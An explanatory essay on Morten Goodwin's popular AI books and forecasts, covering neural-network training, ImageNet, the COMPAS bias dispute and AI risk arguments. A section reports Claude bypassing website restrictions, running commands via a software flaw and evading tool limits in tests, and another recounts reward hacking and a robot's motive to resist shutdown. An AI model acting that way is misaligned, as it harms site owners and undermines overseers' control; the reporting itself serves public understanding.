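# Morten Goodwin's popular books on artificial intelligence, and who wrote "The Invisible Revolution"

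## Two Norwegian books and the technology they explain

*Kunstig intelligens. Den usynlige revolusjonen* ("Artificial intelligence. The invisible revolution") is a popular introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by Per Kristian Bjørkeng, a technology journalist at the Oslo newspaper Aftenposten. Vega Forlag published the 331-page book in 2018 (ISBN 9788282116008). Some references wrongly credit it to Morten Goodwin, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder in southern Norway who often explains the subject to the Norwegian public. Bjørkeng is the only author listed in the book's catalogue entry, Books from Norway's *Artificial intelligence*, which Vega Forlag last updated in October 2019.

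Goodwin's own popular introduction is *AI. Myten om maskinene* (The Myth of the Machines), published by Humanist forlag, probably in 2020. In its description of the book, the publisher dismisses most predictions of robots taking every job and weapons escaping control as invention. Two more books followed in 2026. *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens* (Handbook of Artificial Intelligence) is a guide for students and staff in higher education. It grew out of a series in the university newspaper Khrono, according to Holme and Espeland's *Problematisk håndbok i kunstig intelligens* (2026). *Det teknologiske mennesket*, which Cappelen Damm Agency calls *The Technological Human*, is about how technology and humanity shape each other.

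The mix-up matters when judging Goodwin's record. Vega Forlag advertises The Invisible Revolution with bold statements about medicine and self-driving trucks, and these don't count for or against him.

### Goodwin's position and interests

Goodwin was born in 1980 and trained as a computer scientist. Cultiva (2024), a foundation in Kristiansand, published his CV with a proposal to elect him to its board. He took a master's degree at Agder in 2005 and a doctorate at Aalborg University in Denmark in 2011, with a thesis on the automatic monitoring of government websites. Agder made him associate professor in 2012 and full professor in 2020. In 2017 he co-founded the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, and he has been its deputy director since. He also leads the university's applied AI group, according to the centre's site (CAIR).

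The word "applied" fits his publications. His staff profile at Universitetet i Agder, last changed in September 2023, lists deep neural networks as his research focus, and the papers listed there deal with wounds on farmed salmon, crop yields on Norwegian farms, prostate scans and the electricity demand of holiday cabins. Many others develop the Tsetlin machine, a rival method that learns short, readable logical rules. His CV lists 198 published papers, 42 of them in journals. This record is a good reason to listen to Goodwin on how such systems work and what they can do in a hospital or a fish farm, but a weaker reason to trust him on employment or war, which hardly appear among the titles.

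His reputation is harder to judge. The university, the research centre and Cultiva's nominating committee all describe him as one of Norway's leading experts on AI, but in such similar words that they probably copied one biographical text. Better evidence is the 2023 prize from NORA, the Norwegian research consortium for AI, for his contribution to the AI community, education and public outreach. He gives about 100 popular talks a year and appears regularly on national radio and television. According to his university profile, his main concern is what AI has to offer and how to demystify it. He may well emphasise the technology's benefits as a result, and readers may want to allow for that in his forecasts.

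Goodwin has also had a commercial interest in AI. The university profile presents him as co-founder and lead researcher of AI Experts, a consulting company. The 2025 edition of the company-data page *AI EXPERTS AS* lists a board member, "MG 1980", who owns 25 percent of the shares. The initials and birth year match Goodwin's, though the full name does not appear. The company had no employees and lost about 140,000 kroner in 2024 on income of about 790,000. According to the later edition of *AI EXPERTS AS*, it made a profit of about 276,000 kroner on income of 1.7 million in 2025 and went into voluntary liquidation in 2026. The stake could have influenced his public statements, though the sums were modest. Since 2020 Goodwin has also sat on Personvernnemnda, the state board that hears appeals in privacy cases, which may influence him in the opposite direction.

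### What Bjørkeng's publisher reports of his book

In 2019 Vega Forlag described Bjørkeng as Aftenposten's only dedicated technology journalist and co-director of a weekly web TV programme on technology. He had already written *Nettkidsa* (2011), whose title the publisher translates as "The kids using the web".

The publisher of The Invisible Revolution writes that many people picture AI as robots that may one day arrive, while AI already controls much of their lives through small programs that work in a fundamentally different way from older software. According to the publisher's description, Bjørkeng debunks some myths, gives a crash course in machine learning and describes what to expect if development continues along the same path. The publisher also claims that AI can sway large groups of people, outperform doctors at diagnosis and take a truck from one side of the United States to the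 other. The description is sales copy, and it doesn't specify which diseases, how the comparison with doctors was tested or whether a person sat behind the wheel.

The Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA) also supports the claim about invisibility. Its *Kunstig intelligens* half-jokingly defines AI as getting computers to do what people are still better at. Once a machine does a task well, the task loses its mystery and people see the machine as running an ordinary algorithm. The academy's example is a Norwegian toll station that reads the number plate of a car without a toll tag. Experts would have called that AI thirty years earlier, but drivers now pass through without thinking about it. On this view, AI becomes invisible partly because it works and partly because people keep reserving the name for problems that remain unsolved.

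Vega Forlag also claims in its description that in 2012 a small research group made a breakthrough that will bring the future much earlier than experts had expected. It doesn't name the group or the breakthrough. Judging by the date and the size of the group, it probably means that year's ImageNet contest, which three researchers at the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network. Whether the result deserves such a description depends on how these networks learn. In *Den nye maskinlæringen*, Jan Arne Telle, a computer scientist at the University of Bergen, makes a similar point about the headlines on superintelligence, arguing that people need to understand the machines to deal with such questions.

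### How a neural network learns

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. To make a program recognise cats this way, the programmer would have to describe in numbers what an ear looks like from any side and in any light. In machine learning, the programmer instead fits the program to examples so that it improves at a task. Lovett (2020), in lecture slides from Oslo, describes the most important kind, supervised learning, as learning from data that come with the answers. Lovett lists uses such as interpreting images and speech or predicting avalanches and house prices, and warns that the program reflects any skew in its examples and can turn out prejudiced.

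A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes the sum on. The weights store what the network has learned. They start out random, so the output is useless at first. In training, the network repeatedly produces an output, and each time the program measures the error against the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

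A single unit and a picture of two pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the task is to tell whether a landscape photograph is the right way up. Picture A has a bright sky (upper pixel 1.0) above darker ground (lower pixel 0.5), and its label is 1, for "right way up". Picture B is the same photograph upside down, so its pixels are 0.5 and 1.0 and its label is 0. The unit computes

guess = (upper weight × upper pixel) + (lower weight × lower pixel)

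and after each guess the program changes each weight by

0.4 × error × pixel

where the error is the label minus the guess. The factor 0.4 is the learning rate, which the programmer chooses so that a single example does not overturn everything. With starting weights of 0.10 and 0.30, the first three rounds go like this:

| Round | Picture | Guess | Label | Error | New upper weight | New lower weight |
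|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | A | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 3 | B | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.39 | 0.205 |

Two rounds with picture A cut the error from 0.75 to less than 0.2. But the unit had only learned to give a high value to anything bright, and it gave 0.80 to picture B, the upside-down one. The third round lowers the guess for B to 0.40, but it also lowers the guess for A to about 0.49. If the program goes on alternating between the two pictures, the weights settle near 1.33 and −0.67, which give 1 for A and 0 for B. Light at the top now counts in favour and light at the bottom counts against, a rule the unit learned from the pictures without anyone programming it.

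The rule also works poorly for a photograph of snow under a dark sky. Researchers therefore test a network on pictures that were not in its training data. A network with enough connections can memorise its examples and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Between layers, each unit applies a simple nonlinear function to its sum, for example turning every negative number into zero. Without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, no more capable than the toy above. The program also has to work out how much each weight in the early layers contributed to an error in the output. It does this through backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting at the output and working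 backwards. In networks for images, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures, parts and whole objects.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people labelled by hand. Its yearly contest gave researchers about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds, and then tested their programs on 150,000 others. A program could name five categories for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if none of the five was right.

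*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the winning entry in that year's ImageNet contest. The entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, or roughly 23,000 mistakes on the test set instead of 39,000. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, but one network alone had an error rate of about 18 percent. The runner-up used image features that engineers had designed by hand. That approach had practically stopped improving, since the best entry the year before had also had an error rate of about 26 percent.

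Little of the theory was new. Researchers had been training networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, and since about 1989 they had used networks of this type, which slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture, to read handwritten digits. By now they had more data and computing power. The Toronto network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled pictures supply about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. Even with ImageNet, the network would have overfitted badly without further measures, and with the much smaller collections of earlier years the attempt would have been hopeless. To reduce overfitting, the researchers trained the network on shifted and mirrored cut-outs of each picture. They also switched off a random half of the units in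 some layers at each step, which kept any unit from depending too heavily on a few others.

The chips mattered because training repeats the cycle of guessing and adjusting so many times. The network went through the training set about 90 times, or more than 100 million rounds, each with a vast number of multiplications. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do many multiplications at once. Training took five to six days on two of them. The researchers split the network across both because a single processor did not have enough memory. They wrote that their results could be improved simply by waiting for faster processors and bigger data sets.

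That remark supports Vega Forlag's claim better than the contest score does. The score showed a sudden advance in one skill, naming the main object in a photograph, but was not evidence of progress with trucks or diagnoses. The remark described a way to make further advances without a new theory. It held up for image recognition, where the contest's best error rate fell to about 2 percent by 2017, its final year. In late 2026 the leading systems are language models, neural networks trained to predict text, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

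## What "The Myth of the Machines" says about AI and its dangers

Goodwin's *AI. Myten om maskinene* is about the difference between what AI does today and what people imagine it will do. The publisher, Humanist forlag, writes that hardly any other technology attracts as many myths, and promises a humorous explanation of what AI is, where it came from, what people use it for and what will soon be possible. Goodwin may put these points more carefully in the book. The reviews section on the publisher's page is empty.

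Goodwin also presented the book in a 2021 episode of the same name on the Norwegian podcast LØRN. He recorded an English lecture series for the same podcast. According to the notes to *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 1 introduction*, he covered good and bad sides of AI, debunked myths and explained the difference between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, while general AI could do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Everything the publisher lists as working today is narrow, and replacing all workers would take something close to general AI. The distinction was clearer in 2021 than it is now, when a single language model can write software, translate and tutor.

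The publisher also dismisses the prediction that runaway autonomous weapons will cause extinction. Weapons that choose their own targets already exist. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not describe a loss of control, so the publisher's dismissal of runaway weapons still holds, but autonomous weapons can be dangerous even when they work as intended. Goodwin evidently takes military AI seriously. Science Norway's *Researchers predict 10 ways artificial intelligence will shape the coming years* reports that a later list of forecasts by him and his colleague Per-Arne Andersen opens with "A new arms race".

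### Antibiotics, therapy and a Nazi chatbot

The publisher's examples of AI at its best and worst include no names or dates, so matching them to known cases takes some inference.

The antibiotic is probably halicin. Jonathan Stokes, Kevin Yang, Kyle Swanson and colleagues describe its discovery in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They tested 2,335 compounds for their ability to stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict the result from a molecule's structure. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 of the most promising, and 51 worked. One was an abandoned diabetes drug, which they renamed halicin. In mice it worked against bacteria that had become resistant to every standard antibiotic. The publisher's phrase "new types of antibiotics" is fair because halicin looks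 quite different from older ones, although the molecule itself was not new. A result in mice is also a long way from an approved medicine.

The claim that AI can "work as a psychologist" is looser. The publisher may have had Woebot in mind, a chatbot that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either the chatbot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had eased more in the chatbot group, and anxiety had fallen in both groups. The trial was small and short, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

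Later evidence is stronger. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot built on a language model in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, those who used the chatbot had improved more than those on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, and the researchers monitored the conversations in case something went wrong. Neither trial compared a chatbot with a psychologist.

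The chatbot that praised Nazism is most likely Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users discovered that it would repeat and learn from what they wrote to it. Within a day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it. Peter Lee, then a head of research at the company, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a faulty update to the bot's instructions. Grok was far more capable than Tay, so better technology alone had not fixed the problem.

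### The COMPAS score in numbers

The publisher also writes that AI in the courtroom judges African Americans more harshly than the rest of the population. This almost certainly refers to COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The wording exaggerates the program's role. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, which the judge may consider when making the decision. The program is also a poor example of advanced AI. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) matched its accuracy of about 65 percent with a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

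The accusation of bias comes from the American news organisation ProPublica. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Their companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives these counts (rearrest here means an arrest for a new crime within the two years):

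| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica calculated how many of the defendants who were not rearrested had been wrongly marked as higher risk by COMPAS. This false-positive rate was 44.9 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error also favoured white defendants. COMPAS had given a low score to 47.7 percent of the white defendants who were later rearrested, compared with 28.0 percent of the black defendants who were.

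Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard. Among those it marked as higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. They used the same 805 people, but ProPublica divided by everyone who was not rearrested, while Northpointe divided by everyone with a higher-risk score. The two measures diverge because the groups had different base rates. In these data, the police rearrested 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones.

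In an invented example of the effect, the police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 400 of the 1,000 in another. A program treats the groups alike in two respects: in each, it flags 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct.

- In the first group it correctly flags 300 people. If these make up 60 percent of all flags, there are 500 flags, and 200 are wrong. They fall on the 500 people who stay out of trouble, which gives a false-positive rate of 40 percent.
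- In the second group it correctly flags 240 people out of 400 flags, so 160 are wrong. They fall on 600 people, which gives a rate of 27 percent.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship, which in the terms of this example is

false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − r) / r × c

where b is the base rate, r is the share of flags that are right and c is the share of future rearrests that the program catches. If r and c are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The only exceptions are a program whose flags are never wrong and one that catches nobody. The real gap in Florida was wider than in the example because c differed too: COMPAS caught 72 percent of the black defendants who were rearrested and 52 percent of the white ones.

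Mathematics can't settle which measure a court should care about. A judge wants a score to mean the same for everyone, whereas a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled. The base rates are also disputable because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference comes from policing. The notes to LØRN's *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 2 examples* highlight a remark, presumably Goodwin's, that applies here: "You have to understand the data in respect to your problem". The publisher's sentence about the courtroom is defensible if it refers to false positives, but it leaves out the dispute.

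### The self-driving car and the plastic bag

The publisher's last example is that self-driving cars wrongly categorise people as plastic bags, "with potentially tragic outcomes". The most likely source is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The investigators' findings don't support the detail about the plastic bag.

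The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause before hard braking to avoid needless emergency stops, which used up most of the remaining time.

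Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

The bag may come from a May 2018 report by the technology site The Information, which said Uber had tuned the software to disregard harmless objects, such as a plastic bag floating over the road. If so, the publisher has mistaken an example of what the car should ignore for the label it gave a person. The general point still holds, because the software did misclassify a pedestrian, and she died. But the main faults lay in decisions by Uber's engineers and managers, who had left jaywalkers out of the design and relied on one bored driver as the backup.

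### Does a dangerous machine need to be conscious?

According to the publisher, nobody has any idea how AI could become conscious, show any sign of being alive or have even a simple moral compass. The publisher gives such AI as an example of fantasy, and this is the closest the description comes to giving a reason not to fear the machines.

Elisabeth Austad Asser, who has a doctorate in AI and ethics and works at Goodwin's university, made a related point in Forskning.no's *KI-apokalypse nå?* (2026). The article is partner content, meaning the university's communications staff wrote it and the university paid for it. Asser advises people to listen to the technology companies' warnings, because the technology is powerful, but to remember that AI does not act of its own free will.

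This is a reasonable answer to the film version of the threat, in which a machine wakes up, discovers that it wants to live or to rule, and turns on its makers. If that takes an inner life, and nobody knows how to build one, there is little reason to expect it soon. But the answer is weaker than it sounds, because training can produce abilities that developers don't know how to build, and neural networks regularly learn things that nobody programmed. Researchers also have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so their ignorance is a reason to doubt confident claims in either direction.

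The more serious argument for concern has never depended on consciousness. The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out its core in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), warning that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The argument's best-known advocate today is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The World Economic Forum's *The promises and perils of AI* introduces him as someone who wants to rethink how people design and use algorithms.

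The argument starts with a system that picks the actions that best serve its goal. People who set the goal will almost always leave out something they care about, because nobody can list everything. The system then has no reason to protect what they left out, and will sacrifice it whenever that helps achieve the goal. A more capable system finds more ways to do this, including ways its designers never considered. Staying switched on also helps with most goals. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even without any fear of death.

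Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a harmless case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. It had become good at scoring points instead of racing, and nobody would suspect it of being conscious or malicious.

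This is why several writers define intelligence by results. The physicist Max Tegmark calls it the "ability to accomplish complex goals", according to sive.rs's reader's notes on *Life 3.0*. By that definition, a machine can become more intelligent without any change in what, if anything, it feels. The missing moral compass then looks like a reason for worry, because Russell and Tegmark warn about powerful systems that pursue a goal with no regard for right and wrong. The publisher lists it next to the lack of consciousness as if both were reassuring.

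There are good objections to Russell's argument. A racing program has only its score to go on, while a modern language model has been trained on enough text to identify finishing as the point of a race. Developers also train such models to follow people's intentions and refuse harmful requests, which gives them a sort of moral compass in practice, whether or not they feel anything. In a review of a book by Russell, Ny Tid highlights questions including whether a machine can understand all human preferences. But training can produce a model that understands a preference and still doesn't act on it. Much therefore depends on whether developers can find and correct such failures before their systems become too capable to stop.

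Experts disagree widely about how that will go. One of the experts in the Agder article considers predictions of human extinction poorly supported by research. In the same article, Forskning.no reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than ten percent. Nordic popular science writers disagree too. Fri Tanke's *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023) is the afterword to a new edition of a Swedish book on AI from 2021, probably *Tänkande maskiner* by the mathematician Olle Häggström. Its writer expects AI to transform society within a decade or two, perhaps sooner, and thinks the outcome could be almost limitlessly good or could be extinction. That autumn, Häggström and Goodwin both took part in Vett og vitenskap's panel on the subject, *Om farer og muligheter med kunstig intelligens* (2023).

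### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Recent evidence bears on the argument about wrong goals, though on a small scale. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on things its language model Claude had done, during tests and internal use, that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

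- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

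At least the last two groups fit Russell's argument better than the film version. Claude had a task, met an obstacle that someone had put there on purpose, and got past it. Explaining this doesn't require a wish for freedom or any view on whether Claude is conscious, so a publisher's assurance that nobody knows how to make AI conscious doesn't address the risk to the owners of those websites.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", but it was assessing its own product, and those affected may disagree. The judgement is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic left out details of each case to keep the organisations anonymous. Anthropic has nonetheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

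None of this is nearly as severe as the catastrophes that the publisher says are invented. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It found that even in those incidents, the models kept working on their assigned exercises, except where they tried to end the task.

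## Goodwin's forecasts for work and society up to 2029

Goodwin has made bolder claims on podcasts than Humanist forlag makes in describing his book. Around January 2024, he and Per-Arne Andersen, an associate professor at Agder, made ten predictions for 2029 on the Norwegian podcast *Game Over?*. Science Norway published the list as partner content, but it only paraphrases some of the predictions and attributes them to both researchers.

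Nearly three of the five years have now passed. The predictions stand as follows in December 2026:

| Prediction for 2029 | Speaker | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| An arms race in AI weapons | Both | On course, but it had already begun |
| AI-made entertainment is the norm | Goodwin | Off course |
| Exams no longer exist | Goodwin | Off course |
| AI helps politicians decide | Goodwin | On course |
| Fewer tasks for people, more meaningful jobs | Both | Too vague |
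| Many protests against AI | Andersen | Too vague |
| Coding is a thing of the past | Goodwin | On course for writing code, off course for the job |
| Tiny robots repair the body | Both | Off course |
| AI explores space | Goodwin | Too vague |
| No true general AI | Both | Depends on the definition |
| Assistants anticipate people's wishes | Andersen | On course for software, off course for robots |

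The table has eleven rows because Andersen's remark about protests belongs to the prediction about work.

### Coding and the people who do it

"Coding will become a thing of the past," Goodwin said, because people will instruct computer programs to write the code for them. He had been following the idea for some time. In the University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence as software developer*, he compared AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind released in February 2022, to Google Translate, except that it translated a description of a task into code. AlphaCode worked largely by trial and error, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem, discarding those that failed the example tests and submitting at most ten. In programming contests it did about as well as the average human entrant.

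Language models now do far more than that. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to existing software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the score is read as the share of changes accepted, maintainers would still reject about half of the model's work. Goodwin had expected people to keep a role in this work, with "purchasing competence" mattering more, since anyone who orders an app from an algorithm has to know what to ask for.

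The article goes further than his quotation and lists software development among the jobs that will disappear within a few years. Employment figures don't support that so far. In the Washington Post's *More than a quarter of computer-programming jobs just vanished*, Andrew Van Dam (2025) reported that the number of American "programmers" had fallen by 27.5 percent in two years. In the official statistics, these are mostly people who write code to someone else's specification. The much larger group of "software developers", who also design the software, had shrunk by only 0.3 percent. Goodwin's remark would predict roughly this split, although technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic.

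Young developers have done worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers had held up. Both sets of figures predate the current models, so the decline may have spread since.

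### Fewer jobs or better ones?

Goodwin and Andersen expected fewer tasks to need people by 2029, and the remaining jobs to be more meaningful. In the Digi.no opinion piece *KI rammer skjevt* (2026), Alexander Haneng of the business network Digital Norway summarises an August 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 800 occupations in large Western economies. He concludes that AI is taking some very specific jobs rather than jobs in general. Call centres are the hardest hit, with employment 39 percent below normal in the United States and 33 percent below in Canada. Haneng worries most about newcomers, who are the first to find it harder to get into work.

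Forecasts of job losses often start from the share of tasks that AI can do. In *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste*, Morsing (2026) reports that researchers at CAISA, a Danish research centre, warn against reading such figures as predictions of lost jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes the same distinction between tasks and jobs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI takes over 40 percent of the work in an occupation. Each employee can then produce 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as much as before. If demand stays the same, employers need only 60 percent of their staff. If lower prices lead customers to order 67 percent more, employers need everyone. Lower prices probably do increase demand for software, but few people will ring customer service more often because calls have become cheaper to answer. That may be part of the reason call centres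 have suffered more than software companies.

Goodwin's case for more meaningful work depends on separating two needs that jobs meet: money for food and rent, and meaning in life. He thinks people often tie the two together without good reason. If he is right, a society could replace the income of people who lose their work, and they could find meaning elsewhere. The article also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether workers or the owners of capital will gain when AI replaces workers. This leaves the argument about replacing lost income incomplete.

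Andersen was less confident about the second half. He thinks people who lose their jobs may feel they are losing their identity, and he expects many protests. Old evidence supports him. In *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel (1933) described an Austrian village after its only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before. But they had also become very poor, so the study can't separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income, as a test of Goodwin's view would need to do.

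The remaining jobs can also get duller. Klassekampen's *Hva om KI ikke stjeler jobben din* (2026) reports a case from a book by the journalist Sarah O'Connor. Petr, a Czech translator of Netflix subtitles, enjoyed making American jokes funny for people in Prague. After ChatGPT arrived in 2022, his clients began sending him subtitles that AI had already translated, and his job became checking them. One translator's case is weak evidence about work in general, but it fits Goodwin's forecast badly because AI took over the part of the job he liked. Goodwin named no measure of meaning, and Andersen gave no number of protests, so neither forecast can be clearly proved wrong.

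These forecasts seem far from The Myth of the Machines, whose publisher calls the prediction that robots will soon replace everyone at work mostly invention. Goodwin may have changed his mind, and the release of ChatGPT between the book and the podcast would have been a good reason to. A year after the podcast, he went further in University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence will take over journalism within five years* (2025), predicting that newspapers as people know them would largely be gone by 2030, with AI replacing journalists and editors and producing personalised news. He didn't welcome this, and expected people to end up in political bubbles.

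But the positions are compatible, since the publisher rejected the idea that everybody would be replaced in the near future, while Goodwin later named particular occupations and still expected people to have jobs in 2029. He may also have had a longer period in mind by then. In its description of The Technological Human, Cappelen Damm Agency writes that technology is reshaping work and that human control is gradually slipping, but gives no figure or date for job losses. Goodwin doesn't explain a change of view in any of these texts, so it remains unclear whether his view changed.

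### Typographers and Hollywood

Goodwin expected AI-made films, music, books and games to be "the new standard" by 2029, and thought Hollywood's unions could do little about it. He compared them to the typographers' unions, which were strong in the 1980s until computers and printers made their strength irrelevant. The reasoning is that a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers' skills. In 1986, for example, Rupert Murdoch moved his London newspapers to a computerised plant in Wapping and dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers, and the papers kept coming out.

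Some workers, though, have won protections when facing automation. In 1974 the New York typographers couldn't stop automation at the Times and the Daily News, but they bargained while the papers still needed them and accepted it in return for jobs for life. Hollywood's writers did something similar in 2023, a few months before the podcast. After a strike of 148 days, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and not to use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

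The comparison is also weak because audiences often care who is singing, whereas readers never cared who had set the type. Music is the best test because AI already produces it in bulk. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3 percent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play the tracks and collect the royalties. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45 percent of all streams.

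Deezer's figures somewhat understate the potential demand, because the service labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, and because any new song competes with decades of older music. Even so, people would have to listen to far more AI music for it to become as normal in listening as it already is among uploads. Goodwin's later forecast is also hard to reconcile with his first. In 2025 he and Jahn Thomas Fidje, a doctoral student at Agder, predicted that the first commercially successful film with an AI-made script, animation and music would come by 2030. If the first success may take that long, such films can hardly be the standard in 2029.

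### Exams

"I don't think exams will exist in five years," Goodwin said. He asked why anyone should test something that AI does better than people. He expected universities to survive in a very different form. He thought primary and secondary schools would remain because children learn social skills and basic knowledge there.

Norwegian policy is moving the other way. In March 2025 the government appointed a committee on AI in higher education, led by the physicist Anders Malthe-Sørenssen. At the minister's request, the committee gave early advice on exams and grading in *Foreløpige vurderinger* (Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget, 2025). Its final report, NOU 2026:14, followed on 6 November 2026. Bergflødt (2026) reports in *Kritisk å få opp KI-kompetansen blant ansatte i universitetene* that the committee wants universities to hold more supervised exams and phase out short home exams.

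AI is the reason for both recommendations, because the examiner can no longer tell who did the thinking when a student writes at home. Software meant to detect AI text doesn't solve this, as Malthe-Sørenssen explained in *KI-detektorer er ikke veien å gå* (Oksholen, 2026). It may flag a student who did all the thinking but let AI polish the language, and miss one who let AI do everything and then rewrote the text. He warned that this can damage trust in diplomas and weaken the universities' role in certifying what students can do. The committee also wants universities to document oral exams, preferably on video. Cheating cases have increased since ChatGPT appeared, as Holme and Espeland mention in their criticism of the advice to students in Goodwin's handbook.

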